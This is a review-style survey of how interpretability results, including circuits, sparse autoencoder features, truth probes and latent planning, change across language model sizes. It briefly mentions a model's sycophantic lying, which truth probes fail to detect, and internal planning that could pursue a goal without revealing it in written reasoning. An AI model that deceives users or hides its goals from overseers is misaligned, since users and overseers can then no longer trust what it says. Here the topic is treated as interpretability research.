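| Model | Heads in total | Heads sharing one key-value set | John-and-Mary | Induction | Factual recall |
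|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The contrast is large, especially for factual recall. Venkatesh argues that shared keys and values create bottlenecks, and that large models with grouped-query attention may therefore be easier to analyse than researchers assume. That would help research on frontier models, many of which use this design or a similar one. But the evidence has several weaknesses.

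A removal in Pythia disables one head, but removing a key-value set in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven heads that depend on it, which is half the attention layer in the two smaller models. If every removal in Qwen2.5 disabled a whole group, the induction counts of 2, 6 and 6 would correspond to as many as 14, 36 and 42 heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. The difference between the families on induction would largely disappear, as would the smaller difference on the John-and-Mary task. Only the gap in factual recall is too wide for this to explain.

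In factual recall, though, the crucial heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so removing part of it may damage the model's processing of text in general. Wang and colleagues similarly found that they could remove any single MLP from GPT-2 small except the one in the first layer and keep good performance on their task. The most important head for the John-and-Mary task is also in layer 0 in the same two Qwen2.5 models, which is suspicious because naming a capital and tracking a repeated name have little in common.

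In control experiments, Venkatesh removed heads in other layers, which did little harm and sometimes improved performance. This shows that layer 0 is special, but not that it contains a circuit for the task. A better control would remove the layer 0 heads and measure how well the model predicts unrelated text. If those predictions also collapsed, the model would need the heads for predicting text in general.

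The results for factual recall are also inconsistent. Venkatesh reports a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with the smaller model needing eight removals and the larger ones needing one, but the paper's table of results lists one removal for all three. The text also attributes a 97.2 per cent loss of accuracy in the 1.5-billion model to removing a single key-value set, while the accompanying table gives that figure for removing all of layer 0. Unlike the others, the smallest model loses only 36.4 per cent of its accuracy when layer 0 is removed. That may be a real effect of size, but the explanation would be quite different depending on whether the smallest model needs eight removals or one.

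Pythia is also less uniformly spread out than the contrast suggests. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, rather than only those known to all three, the circuit became more concentrated with size. The number of heads that had to be removed fell from 36 at 1.4 billion parameters to 4 at 6.9 billion, and disabling layer 16 alone completely destroyed the 6.9-billion model's performance. On the shared facts, the circuit spread out from 50 heads to 93 over the same range. The induction circuit grew from 22 heads to 28, but its share of all heads fell from 5.7 to 2.7 per cent.

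The result for the smallest Pythia model conflicts with other research. Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in the 160-million-parameter model, which did worse than chance at continuing the sequences. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerge early in training in most Pythia models, and the John-and-Mary circuit in the 160-million-parameter model seems to depend on them. Makou and colleagues report that the same model copies from repeated sequences with at least 92.9 per cent accuracy. The prompts may explain the conflict. Makou and colleagues repeated five tokens before asking for the next one, whereas Venkatesh repeated only one, which gives a weak model much less context. The circuit may be present in the small model but too weak to show on Venkatesh's test.

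Even if all the measurements were sound, they could not isolate the effect of attention design, because the families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges this and calls for a comparison of matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The study gives good reason to be careful about comparing head counts across families, but it does not establish that architecture matters more than size.

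### One mechanism can look like several circuits

Counting and comparing circuit parts can mislead even within a single model. Makou and colleagues tested whether Pythia uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to supply the target. They divided the words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a mixed condition. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five model sizes, with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

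The search method, ACDC, goes through the model's edges and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. The circuits it found differed consistently between bands. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits for two different bands shared on average only 37 per cent of the edges that appeared in either. From overlap alone, the model would seem to have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

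Although the circuits differ in structure, Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that they compute different things, a pattern they call phantom specialization. They started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those found only for one band, such as rare words. The improvement on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent as large as on the band where the search had found the edges. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges common to at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that was missing with only the edges common to all five.

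Much of the difference comes from the search itself. A model often has several routes that can do the same job, and once the method has deleted one, it has to keep another. Small differences in the input can determine which one it keeps. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the circuits from three searches on the same frequency band shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their edges. Yet circuits from different searches worked almost equally well on one another's test data.

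In a size series, a fall in the share of common edges could easily be mistaken for a trend towards more specialised circuits. The share of edges common to all five conditions fell from 74 per cent in the 70-million-parameter model to 27 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but in the functional test the supposedly specialised edges were most interchangeable in the largest model. Larger models probably offer the search more equivalent routes to choose from.

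How researchers test a circuit can create another false trend. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this looser test, compared with keeping only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. It can therefore make circuits in large models look far more faithful than they are. Makou and colleagues include Tigges and colleagues among the studies that work at this coarser level. Tigges and colleagues did compare heads and steps that way, but their 80 per cent test replaced the activations on individual edges outside the circuit.

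These methods can detect specialization, at least in small models built to have it. The researchers tested this by training small models on a task with two rules, which required them to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The search then found different circuits for the two rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. However, the main results cover only Pythia models up to 1.4 billion parameters and two simple tasks, and they do not rule out differences within individual components.

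Researchers cannot apply the most informative of these tests across model sizes. The test adds edges found for rare words to a circuit for common words, which is possible because both belong to the same model. An edge from the 410-million-parameter model cannot be added to a circuit in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Comparisons between sizes therefore have to rely on more abstract descriptions of what a circuit's parts do.

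### When a different type of head takes over

Those descriptions can hide a change in mechanism if researchers look only for the heads they expect. In-context learning is the ability to perform a new task from examples in the prompt. Given ten words with their opposites, a model can supply the opposite of an eleventh. The 2022 paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued that induction heads may be the main mechanism behind most in-context learning. It warned that this is harder to establish in larger models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

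Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this against a rival explanation in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The rival is the function-vector head, whose output encodes the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find such heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts for that task. The head's score is

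S = f(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − f(y | shuffled prompt),

where f(y | …) is the model's output for the correct answer y. A high score means that the head can supply the missing task. For induction heads, they showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

Yin and Steinhardt scored attention heads as induction heads and as function-vector heads, and took the top 2 per cent on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores were related, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction. Removing induction heads could therefore do harm because some of them also carry task information. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top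 heads of each type except those that also ranked among the top heads of the other.

In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads caused a large drop. The gap widened with model size. Induction heads do matter in the smallest model, so a researcher who had studied only that model would have wrongly expected them to matter in a larger one.

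This change was not visible in the heads' own scores. Induction scores were similar across sizes, and function-vector scores showed no clear trend, with unusually high peaks in Pythia's 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models. Both models have wide heads for their size, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest may strengthen function vectors. They also added the combined output of the top function-vector heads to each model's activations on prompts with shuffled answers, which restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter one. Brown and colleagues had found that model's middle layers unusual, and its narrow heads could explain both irregularities.

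The conclusion also depends on the definition of in-context learning. The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrinks as models get larger. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from measuring different abilities.

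The order in which heads form during training may help explain the change. In Pythia, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start as induction heads and lose that behaviour as they begin to encode tasks. Yin and Steinhardt saw no change in the other direction, and they conjecture that induction is a step towards the more complex mechanism. The smallest models may lack the capacity to get much further, which would explain why induction heads still matter as much in them. A direct test of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture would suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

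### What "the same circuit" can mean

Claims that a circuit survives an increase in size can refer to its parts, its algorithm or its function, and these need different evidence.

Individual heads do not correspond between models, so models can have the same parts only in the sense of having the same types of head. Tigges and colleagues found this to be nearly true across model sizes in Pythia. Having the same types of head proves little by itself about how a model works, because a type's contribution can differ between models. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, and larger models still have induction heads even though these matter less for learning from examples.

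Two models share an algorithm if they go through the same intermediate steps, regardless of which heads carry them out. For the John-and-Mary task, the strongest claim the evidence supports is that Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters share an algorithm in this sense. The evidence is biased, though, because researchers looked for the steps they already knew from GPT-2 small. If a model also used a second method, it would show up only as the part of the effect that the known heads do not explain.

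Saying that circuits in two models have the same function is the weakest claim if it means only that the models give the same answers, because any two models that solve the task meet that standard. The small and large models in Yin and Steinhardt's study can both learn from examples, but they depend on different attention heads. Makou and colleagues use a stricter standard, in which one circuit can replace another inside the same model, but this test can't be applied between models of different sizes.

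The algorithm is the most useful level for making predictions about a larger model. The number of heads in GPT-2 small's circuit, 26, is weak evidence of how many a frontier model would use. But if the algorithm is the same, the larger model should contain a signal that marks the repeated name, and replacing that signal with one from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink should change the answer to "John". Someone with access to the model could test this. The largest models whose circuits or heads these studies analysed have about 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, where circuit analysis has had mixed success.

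## Do features stay, sharpen or split?

In the models researchers have compared, concepts keep much the same arrangement relative to one another as size changes. Individual features are harder to follow from one size to the next, partly because sparse autoencoders find different features each time researchers train them, even on the same model. The best evidence of sharpening comes from Llama 2, whose larger models separate true from false statements in a more general way than the smallest one. Some features also seem to split into more specific ones, although training a larger autoencoder on the same model can produce the same effect.

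### Matching features between models

Features, like whole layers, cannot be compared directly between models of different widths. For example, a feature's direction has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

One way to match features across two models is to correlate their activations. Researchers run the same text through both models and record how strongly each feature responds to every token. If one feature in each model responds to the names of months and little else, the two records will correlate strongly, and the researchers treat the features as a pair. Both models have to divide text into the same tokens, which mostly limits the method to models from one developer. Paired features respond to the same text, but they may not have the same effect on the output.

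The alternative is to choose a set of concepts, measure the distances among them inside each model, and compare the two sets of distances. This is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Suppose that model A represents each emotion with two numbers and model B with three:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| happy | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| grateful | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 3) |
| angry | (0, 4) | (3, 3, 0) |

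The coordinates have nothing in common, but the distances do:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| happy and grateful | 3 | 2 |
| happy and angry | 4 | 3 |
| grateful and angry | 5 | 4.1 |

Both models put the pairs in the same order. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two models. Here every d is zero, so ρ is 1. If model B had placed "happy" nearer to "angry" than to "grateful", the first two ranks would swap, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would fall to 0.5. Three pairs can come in only six orders, so a perfect score would occur by chance one time in six. Real studies use more concepts: 21 emotions, for instance, give 210 pairs.

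### What comparisons within families find

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods. The researchers paired each autoencoder feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with its own. They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, kept only pairs with at least one top token in common, and removed cases where several features had the same partner. This left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs. They then compared the geometry of the remaining features using RSA and a more permissive measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA reduces each set of features to its main directions, finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best between the two models, and averages the correlations.

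Lan and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Pythia and within Gemma 2. In Pythia, the middle layers of the 70-million-parameter model best matched the middle layers of the 160-million model. In Gemma 2, layer 11 of the 2-billion model and layer 21 of the 9-billion model shared a good deal of structure when measured with SVCCA, which allows for stretching and rotation. They scored 0.70, while random pairings of the same features scored 0.009. The distances between features, which RSA compares, agreed only loosely, with a score of 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero.

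Son, Rathore and colleagues (*Semantic Convergence*, 2025) applied much the same method to the same two Gemma 2 models and got similar results. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layers 14 and 19 and stayed at 0.64 or above across the middle layers, but was about 0.35 in the early ones. They suggest that practitioners could build interpretability tools on the smaller model and deploy them unchanged on the larger. The evidence does not support this, because a high SVCCA score only means that some linear transformation relates the two sets of features. A tool built for the smaller model's vectors of 2,304 numbers would need that transformation before it could work on the larger model's vectors of 3,584.

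Son and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested particular concepts. Features for "nature" and "people" taken together scored 0.63, while those for "country" and "people" scored 0.03, below the 0.13 they got from shuffled pairs. They suggest that the second combination is unnatural. However, they measured the two combinations at different layers of the larger model, which could also explain the difference.

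Lan and colleagues' score of 0.70 covers only the features that passed their filters, so a model could score well even if many of its features had no counterpart in the other model. The two Gemma 2 models may also be unusually alike because Google distilled both.

Hu and colleagues covered more sizes, including six Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and six Pythia models from 0.4 to 12 billion. They measured the relations among about 300 words placed in the same prompt. For each of 40 words, they also measured the relations among 100 of its occurrences in Wikipedia. At matching relative depths, the CKA score was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers. To check that the agreement between models reflected more than the words themselves, they randomly reassigned words to prompts, and the agreement fell substantially.

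They also used one model to make predictions about another. For example, to predict how a prompt would move the representation of a new word in Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the movements of other words in Llama, giving more weight to words that moved like the new word in Qwen2.5 7B. These predictions were much better than ones made with shuffled weights. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, and it shows that the structure carries over between different developers' models of roughly the same size. The target models all had 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the result leaves open whether a small model could predict a much larger one.

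*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 21 emotions across 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each emotion, Jeong averaged a model's activations at the end of short passages describing someone who felt it, then subtracted the average over all emotions. Jeong compared the models using the layer in each where the emotions were most distinct. The closest match between different models was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with an RSA score of 0.92. The layers used for these two models were also at nearly the same relative depth, 39 and 38 per cent.

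This is the study's only comparison of sizes within one developer's line of models. The smaller model may have inherited its arrangement of emotions, since Meta derived it from larger Llama 3.1 models. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B have no such connection and still scored 0.81, which is better evidence that models arrive at similar arrangements independently.

These scores are comparable only if researchers use the same procedure throughout. When Jeong extracted emotion directions from the same model in two ways, from passages it read and from stories it wrote, the two sets matched at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. The base version of Gemma 3 1B is a separate problem because nearly all its activations point the same way, and it scored about 0.20 against every other model. A researcher who compared it with larger Gemma 3 models could easily conclude that the usual arrangement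 of emotions appears only in larger models, even though the method does not work reliably on the small one.

### How well does a model match itself?

Random pairings show what score to expect if two models have nothing in common. The score between two autoencoders for the same model is just as important. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets their starting parameters.

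Within one model, all feature vectors have the same number of dimensions, so the researchers could compare their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average similarity, once using their encoder vectors and once using their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it with the same partner at a similarity of at least 0.7.

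Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Those trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, shared 42 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

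If a feature found in a small model is missing from a larger model's dictionary, the larger model may still have it, because a dictionary trained with another seed might have included it. The 30 per cent figure can't be subtracted from a cross-size score to correct for this, because it relies on cosine similarity, which can't compare features from models of different widths. A fair ceiling would come from applying the cross-size measure to two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds.

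The ceiling may also fall as models grow. Smaller models tended to have more shared features, but the dictionaries also differed in size, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries reduce overlap by themselves. A series could therefore show fewer matches at larger sizes because the autoencoders become less repeatable, even if the models represent the same things. Overlap also rose with longer training, fell when more features could be active at once, and was higher for an older type of autoencoder that penalises total activation.

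*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) later measured the stability of individual features. For each feature in a reference autoencoder, it counts how many of N others, trained with different seeds, contain a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. That count divided by N is the feature's estimated chance of reappearing. Features with an estimate of 0.95 or above count as stable, and those at 0.05 or below as unstable. As the title suggests, a group of features can span the same space in every run even when the individual directions differ.

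Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of several settings on Pythia 70M. With 64 active features per token, 64 per cent of features reappeared in both other runs, compared with 56 per cent at 128 and about 3 per cent at 256. A researcher who chose the last setting would have had almost no reliable features to look for in a larger model.

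They then tried to predict which features were stable from a single run. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary pointed in the same direction. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A predictor that combined this measure with five other statistics reached an AUROC of 0.87. Trained only on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.85 on Pythia 160M and 0.82 on Pythia 410M, almost as well as predictors trained directly on those models. Researchers could use such a predictor to choose stable features before comparing model sizes, at least within Pythia. On GPT-2 small, the predictor did worse than chance until they rescaled its inputs.

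### Truth directions in Llama 2

Linear probes avoid the problem of unstable dictionaries, because researchers choose in advance which property to look for. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple sentences about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger, along with negated or reversed versions.

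Marks and Tegmark plotted each model's activations along the directions in which the activations varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, one direction separated true from false statements of both kinds. They suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties.

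The opposite directions make sense if a model represents something that only correlates with truth, such as how closely two things are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated, so a direction for association would mark both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true. A probe that relies on association will therefore get negated statements backwards.

Marks and Tegmark made each probe by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and using the resulting direction. They trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others, and the probes generalised better in the two larger models. In both of those models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance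 on some of the statements, so the truth probes were not just detecting plausible wording.

To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added θ to the activations for false statements, and subtracted it from those for true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. All the test statements were Spanish translations. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labels true statements true, or the reverse.

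| Statements used to find the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

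These results show less sharpening than the plots do. The direction found from both kinds of number comparison had a much stronger effect in the larger model, but the directions found from cities did not. The direction for likely text also had a large effect, perhaps because true Spanish translations are nearly always the likelier ones. The table has no results for the 7-billion-parameter model, where a contrast would have been most informative.

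Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested the effect of size in eight Llama models. They trained truth probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger Llama 2 13B, so ability may matter more than size, as in the study by Hu and colleagues.

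Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a lenient criterion. The choice of layer could also have affected the result. Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. Llama 2 7B was the only size that failed completely, and they had little basis for choosing its layer because this separation peaked clearly for only one topic.

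How well a truth probe generalises from affirmative to negated statements depends heavily on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, so they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalised well. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression within the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles later, and finally aligned. Probing a small model at too early a layer could therefore produce a poor result that looks like an effect of size.

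*Truth is Universal* (2024) finds at least two relevant dimensions, one that tracks truth in general and another whose relation to truth depends on whether a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will mix them. The paper thus offers an explanation in which a smaller model may already have the general truth direction, but in a weaker form than the other, and growth would change their relative strength. The study leaves open whether its findings apply to larger models.

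Results from other methods fit a trend towards clearer truth signals but do not establish its cause. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports that a detector based on MLP components reached 70.3 per cent accuracy in Gemma 2 2B and 78.4 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 2, accuracy rose from 66.0 per cent in the 7B model to 70.2 per cent in the 13B model. However, larger models have also learned more facts, and a detector can't find a truth signal for a fact the model hasn't learned.

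Even if larger models have a sharper truth direction for simple facts, that direction may not detect their lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes generalised well across most kinds of truth, including logical and ethical claims, but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Some directions were general and others were specific to one domain. Post-training moved the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other kinds. It is therefore risky to extend a trend with size from base models to a frontier assistant, even if the trend is real.

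### When one feature becomes several

A feature splits if a larger model has several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature. To show this with autoencoders, researchers have to rule out dictionary size as the cause. In the research that Paulo and Belrose review, larger dictionaries trained on the same model often replace a general feature with several more specific ones. A specific feature can also suppress a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a feature for that word activates instead.

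Researchers comparing model sizes therefore have to decide how large to make each dictionary. Lan and colleagues used 16,384 features for both Gemma 2 models, which gave the larger model fewer features relative to its width. Lim and colleagues used 16 features for every dimension of the model's width, so larger models had larger dictionaries, which may split features that the models themselves do not. Either choice can affect the comparison, so using several dictionary sizes for each model would be safer, though the computation required becomes a serious obstacle for very large models.

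Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons directly, instead of using dictionaries, in seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text, limiting each probe to a few neurons. On average, the probes needed fewer neurons per property in larger models, so the representations became more concentrated. Some properties had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, some split into finer-grained features, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

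Splitting is one possible reason why removing a French neuron did so much less harm in their largest model. Many features showed no pattern, which suggests that chance also plays a part. The effect of chance is hard to measure with one training run per size.

Researchers can test whether a split is real. Suppose a larger model has separate features for French in recipes and French in news reports, while a smaller one seems to have a single feature for French. Researchers could train a larger dictionary on the smaller model, and a probe to distinguish the two kinds of text there. If the larger dictionary finds both features, the original one was too coarse. If only the probe succeeds, the smaller model has the information but may not store it as separate features. If both fail, the larger model has probably learned a distinction that the smaller one lacks.

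### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Features may sharpen as models get wider, because a wider model has more room to give each concept a distinct direction, so the features should overlap less. But a larger model may also learn more concepts and fill the extra space.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that larger models are easier to interpret, based on models the company designed for the purpose. Guide Labs labels the training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand and adds a concept module between the main network and the output. The module rewrites the network's representation h as

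h̄ = k̂ + û + ε,

where k̂ contains the labelled concepts, û contains concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is what remains. Because the final step is linear, the company can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to every prediction.

It measured how accurately the module detects concepts, how separate the labelled and discovered concepts are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the learned concepts match their labels. All four improved with computing power. Guide Labs then separated the effects of parameters P and training tokens D by fitting

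m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^−α + A_D D^−β),

where m is the measure, e is the value it approaches, and the other constants determine how fast it gets there. Detection and separation depended mainly on the number of parameters, while the match with human labels depended mainly on the amount of data.

Separating parameters from data is a strength, because most open families change both or let their ratio vary. The company also extrapolated from smaller models to forecast four measures for an 8-billion-parameter one. Three came close to the forecast and the fourth was better than forecast. The equation with two variables fitted the results better than one based on computing power alone, with R² values of 0.62 to 0.94 compared with 0.49 to 0.75, though some improvement is expected because it has more adjustable constants.

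None of this shows that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow. Guide Labs trains its models to detect the labelled concepts and keep them separate from the discovered ones. It reports that larger models do both better, but larger models usually do better at whatever they are trained to do. The company attributes the results to its training method and says that researchers expect the opposite trend in standard models. It is also describing its own product, so independent tests would be valuable.

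*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the argument that extra room makes units easier to understand, using nine ordinary image classifiers. The models had 6.8 to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on about a million images, others on 400 million. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Their predictions were no more accurate for larger models.

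Across more than 130,000 responses, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were natural images, and accuracy varied little between models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. The 80 per cent figure overstates how interpretable the units were, because the test images were the ones that activated each unit most and least. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images.

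This is better evidence about ordinary training than the Guide Labs result, but it comes from vision models. The largest has fewer parameters than GPT-2 small, and the nine designs do not form a family. The study also examined individual units, which may be hard to interpret even where sparse features are not. The same experiment could be run on a language model family, with people predicting which of two passages activates an autoencoder feature more. Each model would need several autoencoders with different seeds and dictionary sizes, since otherwise a change in the score could come from the autoencoders rather than the language models.

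## Which mechanisms appear only in larger models?

The best-studied candidate is latent planning, in which a model represents a word before writing it and chooses the words leading up to it to fit. Hanna and Ameisen studied this across the Qwen3 series using sentences that should continue with "an accountant", where choosing "an" over "a" depends on the word that comes next. Their results, along with research on rhyming and two-step factual questions, suggest that parts of a mechanism can develop at different model sizes. Latent planning matters for safety because a model that plans internally could pursue a goal without revealing it in its written reasoning.

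### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a successful probe reveals planning by asking models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, so the information the probe detected at that token had little influence on the choice.

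They therefore define planning by what a representation causes. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word, with at least one other token in between.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write preceding words that make the planned word fit.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is called. In the accountant sentence, a feature for "accountant" meets both conditions if it causes the model to write both "an" and, later, "accountant".

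### From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The article test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each article. Recall of "an" is the share of those 105 descriptions for which the model writes "an". A second test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is" because one dog remains.

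| Qwen3 model | Recall of "an" | Planning features active on "an" sentences | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | zero | very few | low |
| 4B | partial | many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong | just below chance |
| 8B | partial, higher than 4B | many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong | perfect |
| 14B | over 80 per cent | many in both cases | perfect |

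On the second test, the small models could do the arithmetic but failed to use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The article test is less clear-cut, because the smallest models also named the intended noun less often when given the right article.

### Testing whether the features matter

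Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features at the last word of the prompt, "is". A feature counted if it was active there and raised the score of the planned noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They then set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

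Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, while amplifying them made it more likely, with a slightly larger effect from amplification in larger models. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that called for "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. In a control using randomly chosen active features, zeroing occasionally did harm, but amplifying did not help.

A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature happens to point in a direction that directly raises the score of "an", in which case the model would not be using the noun to work out the article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only their direct effect on the output remained. This hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through later features, such as those that prompt the model to write "an".

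The results were weaker in other languages. Qwen3 had few planning features for choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and intervening on them had little effect. In Chinese, a noun determines which measure word comes before it, much as "bread" takes "loaf" in English. In a test on only ten sentences, replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model, and the rate rose with model size to 52 per cent.

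### Rhyming couplets

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead, but a rhyme can constrain a whole line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning further ahead in a rhyming couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

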